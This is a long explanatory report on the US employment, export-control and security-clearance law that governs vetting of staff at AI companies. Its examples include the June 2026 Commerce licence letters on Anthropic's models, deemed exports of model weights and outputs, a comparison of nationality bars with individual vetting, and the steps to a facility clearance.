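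The State Department said in a letter that everyone at courier and visa companies who handled passports must be a US citizen with no felony convictions, and a courier company asked the EEOC about the requirement. In an informal reply, staff at the EEOC (2004) wrote that it wouldn't violate Title VII if a federal statute or executive order imposed it in the interest of national security, but they didn't say whether the State Department's letter met that condition. An AI company that received a similar letter from an agency would need to ask what legal authority was behind it.

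A voluntary vetting programme probably falls outside the exception. The White House's offer of vetting help in NSPM-11 doesn't change this. A court might treat a presidential memorandum as equivalent to an executive order, but this one imposes no vetting requirement. If an agency searched its files and recommended that a company restrict a researcher's access, the company could ignore the advice, so it would be hard to call the recommendation a requirement.

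If a researcher needs a government clearance for a classified project and the government refuses it, the exception lets the company remove her from that project. It wouldn't protect the company if it also used the refusal to take away all her unclassified work, unless a federal requirement covered that work too.

Congress could extend the exception to AI companies by requiring vetting for defined jobs. Employers would then be much safer from discrimination claims, as Wells Fargo was. Their staff would lose a good deal of protection, because courts would have less reason to ask whether each criterion was necessary.

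### Citizenship and export controls

Title VII bans citizenship discrimination only when it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020) goes further, barring employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring, recruitment or dismissal. But it protects only some people, and they are not quite the same group as the "US persons" under export law, to whom a company can give export-controlled technology without a licence.

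| Employee | US person under export law? | Protected from citizenship discrimination by section 1324b? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including by naturalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Recent permanent resident (green card holder) | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident who didn't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible | Yes | No |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | Yes | Yes |
| Holder of an H-1B work visa | No | No |

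Permanent residents usually become eligible for citizenship after five years. Someone who has had a green card for eight years and never applied has therefore lost this protection, although export law still treats them like a citizen. This may affect quite a few Chinese researchers, because China doesn't allow dual nationality and some don't want to give up their Chinese passports.

H-1B holders can still bring a national-origin claim under Title VII, and some courts allow non-citizens to sue private employers under a civil rights law from 1866. California's employment regulations also forbid discrimination based on immigration status, unless the employer can show by clear and convincing evidence that federal immigration law requires it.

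Section 1324b is narrower than Title VII in another respect, because it doesn't mention access or assignments. A company probably wouldn't break it by taking a permanent resident off a sensitive project while keeping her employed, but probably would by dismissing her because she wasn't a citizen. The statute lets employers prefer a citizen over an equally qualified foreigner when hiring, but has no similar exception for dismissals.

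An exception lets employers discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Companies have often assumed that export controls require this, because letting some foreign staff see controlled technology counts as exporting it to their country. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, the law firm Buchalter (2026) tells technology companies to work out their licensing obligations from the citizenship of each foreign worker, and puts the maximum prison sentence for wilful violations at 20 years. A cautious manager could easily conclude that it's safer to employ only citizens.

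The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) states that the export rules contain no hiring requirements and don't oblige employers to limit jobs to citizens. An employer may need a licence before it shows controlled material to someone who isn't a US person, and it may ask about citizenship to find out whether it needs one. But it should ask only people whose jobs involve such material, tell them why, and keep the answers separate from Form I-9, which employers use to check that someone may work in the United States.

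General Motors required permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport for its export check until at least September 2021, according to the Justice Department. The requirement was discriminatory, and it was also unnecessary because permanent residents are US persons and need no export licence. From July 2019 to May 2021 the company also combined the export check with the check on permission to work, so it demanded specific documents from newly hired non-citizens who had a legal right to choose which ones to show. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000, retrain its staff and keep the two checks separate.

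An AI company that re-screens its staff could repeat both mistakes across thousands of people. The simplest way to avoid them is to ask everyone in a given tier whether they belong to any of the groups that count as US persons. Only those who answer no need to give their nationality. If the company also asks about a permanent resident's ties to China, it is doing so for security reasons and can't justify the question by citing export law.

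### Who enforces these laws now

In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX under section 1324b. It alleged that the company had refused for years to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs, and had wrongly said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The case ended without a ruling on that point. After Donald Trump returned to office, the department asked to drop the case, and an administrative judge dismissed it permanently on 24 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

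The Justice Department still handles small cases of this kind. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* includes a Miami manufacturer whose export procedures described US persons incompletely, and which promised in March 2026 to correct them. Another case is a warning for anyone planning to re-examine the documents of existing staff. A property company in Virginia wouldn't accept an employee's proof of asylum when it rechecked his permission to work. It offered him his job back and paid him $30,000.

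Most of the department's effort now goes into protecting Americans from employers who prefer foreigners. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations* that OpenAI agreed to the settlement over such allegations in August 2026. Before sponsoring a foreign employee for a green card, a company usually has to advertise the job to show that no qualified US worker is available. OpenAI allegedly left these jobs off its careers website and required paper applications. The EEOC also published guidance on discrimination against American workers in November 2025, which McCants-Goldman (2025) describes in *EEOC Publishes Guidance on Discrimination Against American Nationals in Employment*.

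This campaign could make vetting harder. In October 2026 the Labor Department suspended this part of the green card process for eight large technology companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026). Most such applications are for people already working for the company on temporary visas. A green card would make them US persons, so the delay keeps them longer in the group whose access may need a licence.

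The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In an executive order signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give this enforcement low priority, and the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of September, complaints based only on disparate impact. A case like the one against BMW is therefore very unlikely while this policy lasts. The policy doesn't affect disparate-treatment claims, so a company that singled out Chinese-born staff could still face a federal investigation.

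The order didn't change the law itself. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. In February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still applied disparate impact to national origin. Employees can also sue without the government's support once the EEOC has notified them of their right to sue. Such suits are difficult. The employees in the Cincinnati and Wells Fargo cases sued privately and lost for lack of statistics, but an AI company's vetting records could supply better ones.

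State law may be the greater risk. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also covers disparate impact, and a state agency enforces it independently of the federal government. The executive order directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules, but this doesn't suspend them. Californians have three years to complain to the agency, compared with 300 days for the EEOC. A researcher who loses her job after a check in December 2026 could therefore file a state complaint as late as December 2029, almost a year after the next president takes office.

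## Export controls and foreign nationals already on staff

US employers generally can't choose staff by citizenship, but export law can require them to keep some non-citizens away from certain information. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover civilian goods, software and know-how that could also have military uses. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

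### From a file to a licence

Suppose a researcher has worked at an AI company for four years on an H-1B visa, and her project now needs a technical file from an aerospace customer. The company has to answer up to five questions before she opens it.

1. Is the file controlled? BIS publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which each one needs a licence. Most unlisted items need none, and published information is outside the rules. BIS can also write to a single company and impose a requirement on it, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.
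2. Would she receive it? The rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release and that potential access isn't one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* If the file is in a folder that she could open but never has, the company hasn't exported it to her.
3. Is she a foreign person, and from which country? A green card would make her a US person. Otherwise what counts is her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
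4. Does an exception apply? Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence.
5. If no exception applies, will BIS grant a licence? The company has to keep her away from the file until it does.

A company can go through these questions before an applicant sees anything, but someone already on staff may have opened a controlled file two years ago. In that case the export has already happened, and a licence granted now wouldn't cover it. The company then has to decide whether to report itself to BIS, and it needs good access logs to know what to report.

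### Weights, code, outputs and use

An AI researcher can come into contact with a model in several ways, and export law treats them differently.

| What a foreign employee gets | Is it a release? | Is a licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably | Not under the control list, which has no entry for them |
| Source code | Yes | Depends on what the code is for |
| A compiled program (object code) | No, the deemed-export rule leaves it out | No |
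| An answer from the model | Yes | Only if the answer contains controlled information |
| Use of the model, without seeing its weights or code | Disputed | Not normally, but Commerce required one for two models in June |

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export-control entry for the weights of the most advanced models and required licences to export them, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Trump administration announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company can therefore let a foreign researcher work with its weights without a licence, unless it has received a letter that covers them.

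Outputs are harder to manage, because nobody can classify an answer before the model has written it. The danger is greatest in testing. Just Security points out that testing whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a chemical weapon could release controlled information to the researcher running the test, even if the model itself isn't controlled.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which is particularly good at finding flaws in software, for government bodies and selected companies. Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

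On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, the company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it exported either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times (2026). The letter expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Staff with green cards should have been exempt because they count as US persons.

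The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company said the jailbreak it had seen exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who gave Politico a different account, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

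Little is public about how Anthropic's staff worked in the meantime. NDTV, summarising a New York Times report, says the White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to remove the models and managers changed their explanation several times. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies getting access, and others later heard that it was a serious security flaw. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so foreign researchers could presumably do some of their work with those. There seems to be no public account of what foreign researchers did if their job was to train or test the two restricted models, or of whether their American colleagues could still use those models internally.

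On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order with a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It also removed the licence requirement for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place for another four days, during which Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos 5, the more tightly held model, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public.

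Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the company had added more safeguards.

Commerce probably wasn't mainly worried about insiders at Anthropic. The exemption of 26 June covered the company's foreign staff as a group. Its published wording didn't distinguish between a British engineer and a Chinese one, and the accounts of it don't mention vetting anyone. Those employees probably lost access because the government used a law that applies to people according to their nationality. But some administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from the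 most advanced models, according to Just Security's account of a report in The Information. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that the president issued in early June.

Commerce could do the same again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The executive order sets up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler also described what might happen to a company that stayed out of this process, saying that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models and that companies now know this, according to S&P Global (2026).

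### Is using a model a "release"?

Fable 5 users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. If giving them those answers isn't a release, Commerce had no power under the deemed-export rule to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using the model. The same dispute arises over users abroad. Reddie (2026) observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay in the country and only access to what the model can do crosses the border.

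BIS's past opinions are the main difficulty for the government. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export if they don't hand over the technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency claims.

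The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will base its argument on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. Commerce could argue that if a rival can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, giving the rival access to the model amounts to giving it the technology.

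The essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. The possibility of extracting something therefore isn't enough for the rule to apply. This is a good answer, although distillation may work better than reverse engineering. A simpler objection is that distillation takes a huge number of questions, while the June order applied from the first one, even if an employee was only asking Fable 5 to fix a bug.

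Commerce could also argue that a model's answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The essay attributes this argument to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Nobody would then dispute that there was a release, because the user receives the answer. But most answers wouldn't help anyone develop a controlled item, and the June letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying which items their answers would help develop.

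The letter's legal basis also didn't fit its scope well. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that could end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered Canadian engineers as well as Russian ones. Commerce has often used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick also cited a law that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law gives the government a better claim to control the models, but the government still has to show that letting someone use them is an export.

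No court has settled the matter. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access.

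A victory for Legion, a customer that only sent questions to the model, might not have helped every researcher at Anthropic. The essay sets aside employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights is probably a "release" however the term is interpreted. For those employees, the argument would be about whether Commerce could control the models at all.

The number of licences an employer needs depends on what counts as a release. Suppose a fifth of the staff at every level are foreign persons at the company from the earlier examples, which has 3,000 staff, including 150 weight custodians. If Commerce sent it a similar letter and only access to the weights counted as a release, the company would need 30 licences. If any use of the model counted, it would need up to 600, and all 600 people would have to stop using the model until the licences were granted.

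The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since found another way to control remote use of chips. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Because the rule controls the chips themselves, BIS doesn't have to argue that logging in to a data centre is an export. The rule doesn't cover when an employee may use a model.

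### Technology control plans for people already in post

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign nationals around controlled technology for decades. They usually do it under a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access the technology and under what safeguards. According to Just Security, BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

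Most companies' export control plans focus on files, but an AI company's plan also has to cover the questions people ask a model. Just Security recommends logging staff's prompts to internal models and the models' responses. A log of file access alone would miss controlled information that a model generates in response to a question. The prompt and response logs will contain any controlled information the model produced, so whoever reviews them has to be a US person or have the right licence. In an office with a works council, the company would also need the council's agreement.

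For existing staff, the company would start with its access map and mark the material that is controlled or likely to be. It would then identify which people with access to that material are foreign persons, and from which countries. An exception will cover some of them. The company can move others to work that doesn't involve the material and apply for licences for the rest. Most foreign employees would probably notice little change, because most never need controlled information.

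The company should also keep its list of foreign-person employees up to date and connect it to its access system. Anthropic had one evening to comply in June, and could hardly have checked the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in that time, but any employer can know in advance which of its own staff are foreign persons. A company with this list could cut off only those employees, and restore their access within minutes if Commerce exempted them.

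Personnel screening is the part of the plan closest to vetting, and the best-known model for it comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's export rules for weapons and the technical data needed to make them. Under section 126.18, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access, but the employer must either rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen the employee for the "substantive contacts" described earlier. An employee found to have such contacts is presumed to be someone who might pass the technology on, and gets no access under this section unless the State Department decides otherwise.

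An American AI company can copy this test but can't use it to avoid a licence. Section 126.18 applies only to foreign organisations that the State Department has already approved to receive American defence technology, and lets them share it with employees of other nationalities. A British arms manufacturer could use it for a French engineer in Bristol, but a San Francisco company would still need its own authorisation to show a French engineer the same data. The section does show that the US government accepts screening by contacts and conduct for weapons technology, which makes it harder to argue that only a passport test is adequate for an AI model.

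Complying with export law and protecting the weights also require different measures. The two-person rule in the SL5 draft makes theft by an unvetted current employee much harder. It does not change the company's export position, because she has received the technology as soon as she can read it, even if a colleague is beside her. An employee with a green card needs no export licence, but the company still has to decide whether to trust her with the weights.

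### Licences for individuals

Each deemed-export application covers one foreign person. The company submits a résumé, and officials use it to judge the risk that the person will pass the technology on. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its technology control plan. This is a fairly limited form of government vetting, because a résumé lists where someone has studied and worked but not who has been contacting them.

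An export licence for an applicant can come through before their start date, but an existing employee has to stop the controlled part of their work while the company waits for one, and their team has to manage without them or stop too. It therefore makes sense to apply before moving someone onto a controlled project. That wasn't possible in June, when the requirement took effect on the day the letter arrived.

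Chinese nationals face the tightest restrictions. The exceptions for nationals of partner countries have no equivalent for China, so a Chinese employee needs an individual licence for any technology that requires a licence for China. ITAR is stricter still, because the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, every citizenship a person has ever held also counts. A researcher who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian under the Commerce rules, but as both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. A green card would make her a US person under both sets of rules, so she would not need a licence under either.

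A company can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the Commerce rules or under ITAR. Just Security concludes that laboratories may have to keep some Chinese nationals away from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as certain chemical and biological tests, while leaving them free to use the models for other things. This is a narrow nationality bar, and it comes from writers who want vetting to replace such bars almost everywhere else. It would have little effect on a company if few of its Chinese staff run those tests, but a Chinese researcher who specialises in them might have to change careers.

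### A nationality bar or individual vetting?

One argument for a bar is that vetting can find so little. A private company can't read an employee's messages or see a second salary paid abroad, and the check in the earlier example missed half of all agents. A bar doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or on an investigator's skill. It also protects against pressure that hasn't started yet. A Chinese law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives who still live in China. A researcher could be loyal at every interview and receive the first threat a week later. A bar also takes effect in a day, while vetting 900 people could take years.

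Supporters of individual vetting reply that a bar doesn't cover everyone who could be recruited. American employees can be bribed, flattered or disillusioned like anyone else, and permanent residents and naturalised citizens may have the same relatives in China as people who are barred. A foreign intelligence service would soon learn of a bar and could look for recruits whom it doesn't cover. Vetting applies to everybody with the same access and can take account of what people do. It also gives the company a chance to hear about approaches. The Google engineer who reported the woman at the gym helped his employer by coming forward, and people are less likely to do that if they think a foreign contact will be held against them.

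The known cases don't settle the matter. A bar on Chinese nationals wouldn't have covered the Serbian engineer at American Superconductor in Austria whom Sinovel recruited. It also wouldn't have covered Alfozan, who is Saudi and denies the charge against him. A bar on all foreign persons would have covered the engineer and perhaps Alfozan, depending on his immigration status. But prosecutors accuse Alfozan of bugging a conference room, and keeping him away from the company's models wouldn't have prevented that.

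Suppose that 400 of the staff at the company of 2,000 are foreign persons, including one of its two foreign agents, and that the other agent is American.

| Measure | Agents stopped, on average | Loyal staff affected |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on all foreign persons | 1 | 399 excluded |
| Vetting everyone | 1 | About 100 flagged |
| Bar, then vetting the rest | 1.5 | 399 excluded, about 80 flagged |

In this example, the bar and the check stop the same number of agents, but the bar affects four times as many loyal people. It also excludes them permanently, while investigators could clear many of the people the check flags. If both agents were foreign persons, the bar would stop two and the check only one. So a bar stops more agents than this check if more than half of all agents are foreign persons, and nobody outside government knows whether that is true.

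A bar does far less harm if it covers fewer jobs. Among 150 weight custodians, a fifth of them foreign persons, it would exclude about 30 people, while vetting would wrongly flag seven or eight. If a stolen copy of the weights would do as much damage as the government fears, excluding 30 people to stop one more agent could be worth it. A bar on merely using the model is much harder to defend, because it would take a basic tool away from every foreign employee, and someone who can only send questions can't steal the weights. The June order imposed such a bar, but Commerce reversed it for Anthropic's staff within two weeks.

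Without a federal requirement, an employer that dismisses or excludes people by nationality could also break discrimination laws, however good its security argument. The government can impose a bar on foreign nationals, as it did in June, but it could limit a future order to jobs with custody of the weights and to nationals of countries of concern, and offer quick licences to people who pass an individual check. That would keep most of the benefit of a bar in the jobs where theft would do the most harm, and would let the Canadian engineer keep working.

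## How a company obtains a facility clearance after hiring its staff

The US government generally investigates a private company's employees only if they need classified information for their work. Before it clears any of them, it has to decide that the company itself can be trusted with such information. That decision is called a facility clearance, although it is about the company and not a building. A decision about an employee is called a personnel clearance.

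The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the NISPOM (National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, applies them to most defence contractors. A company of any age or size can go through the process, so in principle an AI company with thousands of unvetted staff could do so next year, though the process is designed to clear a small part of a workforce.

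### Finding a sponsor

A defence agency wants the 3,000-person company from the earlier examples to adapt its model, and 40 of the company's engineers would need to see secret data.

A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a facility clearance, because the company can't apply for one itself, according to the federal rule *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR). The company must also need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The sponsor can act before the contract is awarded if bidders have to see classified material to compete.

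DCSA turns down requests that don't show such a need. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article on a job board for cleared staff, lists the top five reasons for rejection. One is that the sponsor shows no obvious need for classified access, and another is that the sponsor cites a bidding process with no classified stage. The other three are paperwork mistakes.

Start-ups have long complained that they need a clearance to win classified work and classified work to get a clearance. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a way round this (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The unit will offer low-cost contracts under which a company supplies something as simple as a product roadmap. In exchange, the unit will sponsor the company and,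 if DCSA approves, hold the clearance on the company's behalf for more than a year. The company can then join classified discussions about what the military needs before competing for a large contract.

### The executives go first

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to send in its governance documents and forms. It also has to name a security officer, an official in charge of the insider-threat programme, and a senior manager who is accountable for the whole operation and can't delegate that responsibility. One person may hold more than one of these posts. eCFR's *Procedures* requires everyone in these posts to be a US citizen, except in unusual cases, and to hold a clearance at the same level as the company's.

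A defence contractor doesn't get its clearance if the accountable executive won't submit to an investigation. At technology companies, by contrast, executives do as they like, according to the security recruiter quoted earlier.

Other directors and executives don't always need a clearance. DCSA can require one for anyone with influence over the company's management, or it can let the board formally exclude that person. To do so, the board has to declare that the person won't have access to classified information and isn't in a position to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A director who is a foreign citizen, or who doesn't want to be investigated, could stay on the board this way. The board would find it harder to make that declaration about a founder who runs the research programme.

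The 40 engineers can go through their own investigations at the same time as the company. Each completes the SF-86 questionnaire, gives fingerprints, and has to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing anything classified. DCSA can grant temporary access, normally for a year at most, while an investigation is unfinished, as long as nothing adverse has come up. It can withdraw that access if something turns up later, and the engineer can't appeal.

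### Foreign investors

The company also has to declare its foreign ties on a form called the SF 328. DCSA uses the answers to decide whether the company is under "foreign ownership, control, or influence". A company meets this definition if a foreign interest, such as an investor, has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or damage a classified contract, even if that power has never been used.

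A company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get a facility clearance until it has dealt with that foreign involvement. Under the rules in the eCFR, the remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor can't get at classified information |
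| Has a right to a board seat but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to the most sensitive material may need separate approval |
| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares, and the company can do any classified work |

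Under all of these except the board resolution, the company also needs a technology control plan for its non-citizen employees.

DCSA's concerns go beyond shares, and it can ask a company to renegotiate foreign loans, reduce its foreign income, or physically separate the part of the business that does classified work. An AI company with customers all over the world could find the form itself a burden. NISPPAC (2026), the committee where officials and contractors discuss these rules, reports that a contractors' representative complained at a meeting in March about a question that covers any agreement with a foreign person. She said answering it took months of internal coordination over commercial arrangements that had no bearing on security.

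Ownership checks may soon reach companies with no classified work. Covington's *Proposed rule issued to implement expanded FOCI disclosure and risk mitigation requirements* (2026) describes a Pentagon proposal of 7 May that would require the same form for most defence contracts above $5 million. The Pentagon estimates this would affect nearly 40,000 companies. Ordinary commercial products would be exempt unless a senior official decided a particular contract posed a risk, so an AI company selling access to its standard model might or might not be covered. The proposal concerns a company's owners and wouldn't lead to checks on its researchers.

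### How long it takes

DCSA says it can't give a timeline for a facility clearance because there are too many variables. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, told a conference in September that a new process for start-ups had cut the time to between a fifth and a sixth of its previous length, according to Vincent. The agency now works through the requirements for people, premises and systems in parallel instead of in order, and uses AI to sort cases. People outside the agency can't convert the reduction into days without a starting figure.

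There are better figures for personnel clearances. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports DCSA's latest averages for contractors' employees applying for the first time.

| Stage | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

Older figures are much lower. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a government progress report, gives averages of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025. Those averages cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, while DCSA's new figures cover all of them. This can't explain the whole gap, because if both Secret figures described the same set of cases, the slowest tenth would have taken an average of more than three years. The older report also covers agencies across the government and an earlier period, and waiting times for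 contractors have been rising.

Data on processing times have been unreliable. GAO cites a 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations, several of which didn't record or report their times accurately. They also calculated the times in different ways.

Deciding a clearance case takes longer than investigating it. A DCSA official told the March meeting that the agency had worked through its unfinished investigations, which sent a large number of cases to the people who decide them and created a backlog of about 12,000 at that stage. An AI company that hired investigators to get through its vetting queue, without adding anyone to judge their findings, would probably create a similar backlog on a smaller scale.

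DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. One official said the agency was trying to use it for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Some checks may now take hours, but average times don't yet reflect this.

Accrediting a secure facility can take longer than clearing staff. A contractors' representative told the March meeting that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. If the company of 3,000 starts everything at once, its engineers could have their clearances after about eight months and then have to wait for a facility where they can use them. A pilot scheme lets small contractors and universities rent space on a provider's classified systems instead of building their own, but a large AI company might not qualify.

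### What happens to everyone else

Clearing some employees changes little for the rest of the workforce. The rule requires contractors to request clearances for the minimum number of employees necessary, and forbids them to build up a "cache of cleared employees". If the company needs clearances for 40 engineers and about ten managers and security staff, nobody investigates the other 2,950 people, and they can't see the classified work.

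The company therefore has to keep the two groups apart. It can put a cleared team in a secure area of the existing office. It can also use a separate site, but the head office must then hold a clearance at least as high as that of any branch. If it uses a subsidiary, DCSA assesses the parent and the subsidiary separately and doesn't always require the parent to have a clearance. The standard wording for excluding directors also covers whole companies, so a parent with foreign investors on its board may be able to stay outside the arrangement. The drawback of a subsidiary is that when the model misbehaves on a classified system, the researchers who understand it best may work for the parent and be unable to investigate.

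New recruits are often easier to clear than existing staff. A company can request an investigation before a recruit's first day if the recruit has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of getting the clearance. If a recruit already has a clearance, the government will normally accept the earlier investigation, which saves months. A manager in a hurry therefore has good reason to fill the cleared team with new recruits instead of moving existing staff onto it.

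Non-citizens can't get a clearance. This excludes more people than the export rules do, because it also excludes green card holders. If 30 of the company's 150 weight custodians are foreign persons and another 20 have green cards, an export order would affect 30 people and a citizenship requirement would affect 50.

In rare cases, an employee who isn't a US citizen can receive an exception called a Limited Access Authorization. The employee must have unusual skills that a particular contract urgently needs, and no suitable US citizen can be readily available. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the authorisation goes no higher than Secret, covers one project and ends with it. The company first needs an export licence or a written decision that the government may disclose the information to that person. It must also submit a technology control plan. The employee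 then goes through the investigation normally used for Top Secret, and can't have temporary access in the meantime. The authorisation never covers intelligence information, which would rule out much of the work an AI company might do for a spy agency.

### AI companies with defence partners

OpenAI and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton announced a partnership in June 2026 to supply AI for national security work (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*). A month later CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, partnered with Leidos, another large contractor, to offer secure cloud services for intelligence and defence missions (Edwards, 2026, *Leidos, CoreWeave Team Up on Secure AI for National Security*).

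An AI company could avoid much of this process by partnering with a contractor that already has cleared staff and secure premises. The AI company can supply the model and let the contractor's staff run it on classified data. The AI company's own engineers need clearances only if they have to see that data, for example to find out why the model gave a bad answer. But the contractor must hold the main contract with the government, because the company that holds it needs a facility clearance even if only its subcontractors access classified information.

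Outsiders can't easily tell which AI companies have a facility clearance, partly because the rule forbids companies to use one in advertising. Companies can still advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. OpenAI asks for one in its advert for an insider-risk investigator, which suggests that it has some use for cleared staff, though it may just want people with government experience.

### New duties for people who already had clearances

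The government has also added requirements for contractor staff it had already cleared. In December 2020 the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned the contractors' security manual into a federal regulation. It also extended to everyone with a clearance a duty to report matters such as private foreign travel.

The regulation took effect on 24 February 2021 and gave companies until 24 August to comply, according to Adamo Security's *Answers to frequently asked questions about 32 CFR Part 117*. The government then delayed the reporting duties for another year. So it took 20 months from publication to get existing staff to report on themselves, even though their companies already had security officers and employees used to answering such questions. An AI company that wants its researchers to report foreign contacts and travel, as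 the SL5 draft proposes, will probably need more than a few weeks.

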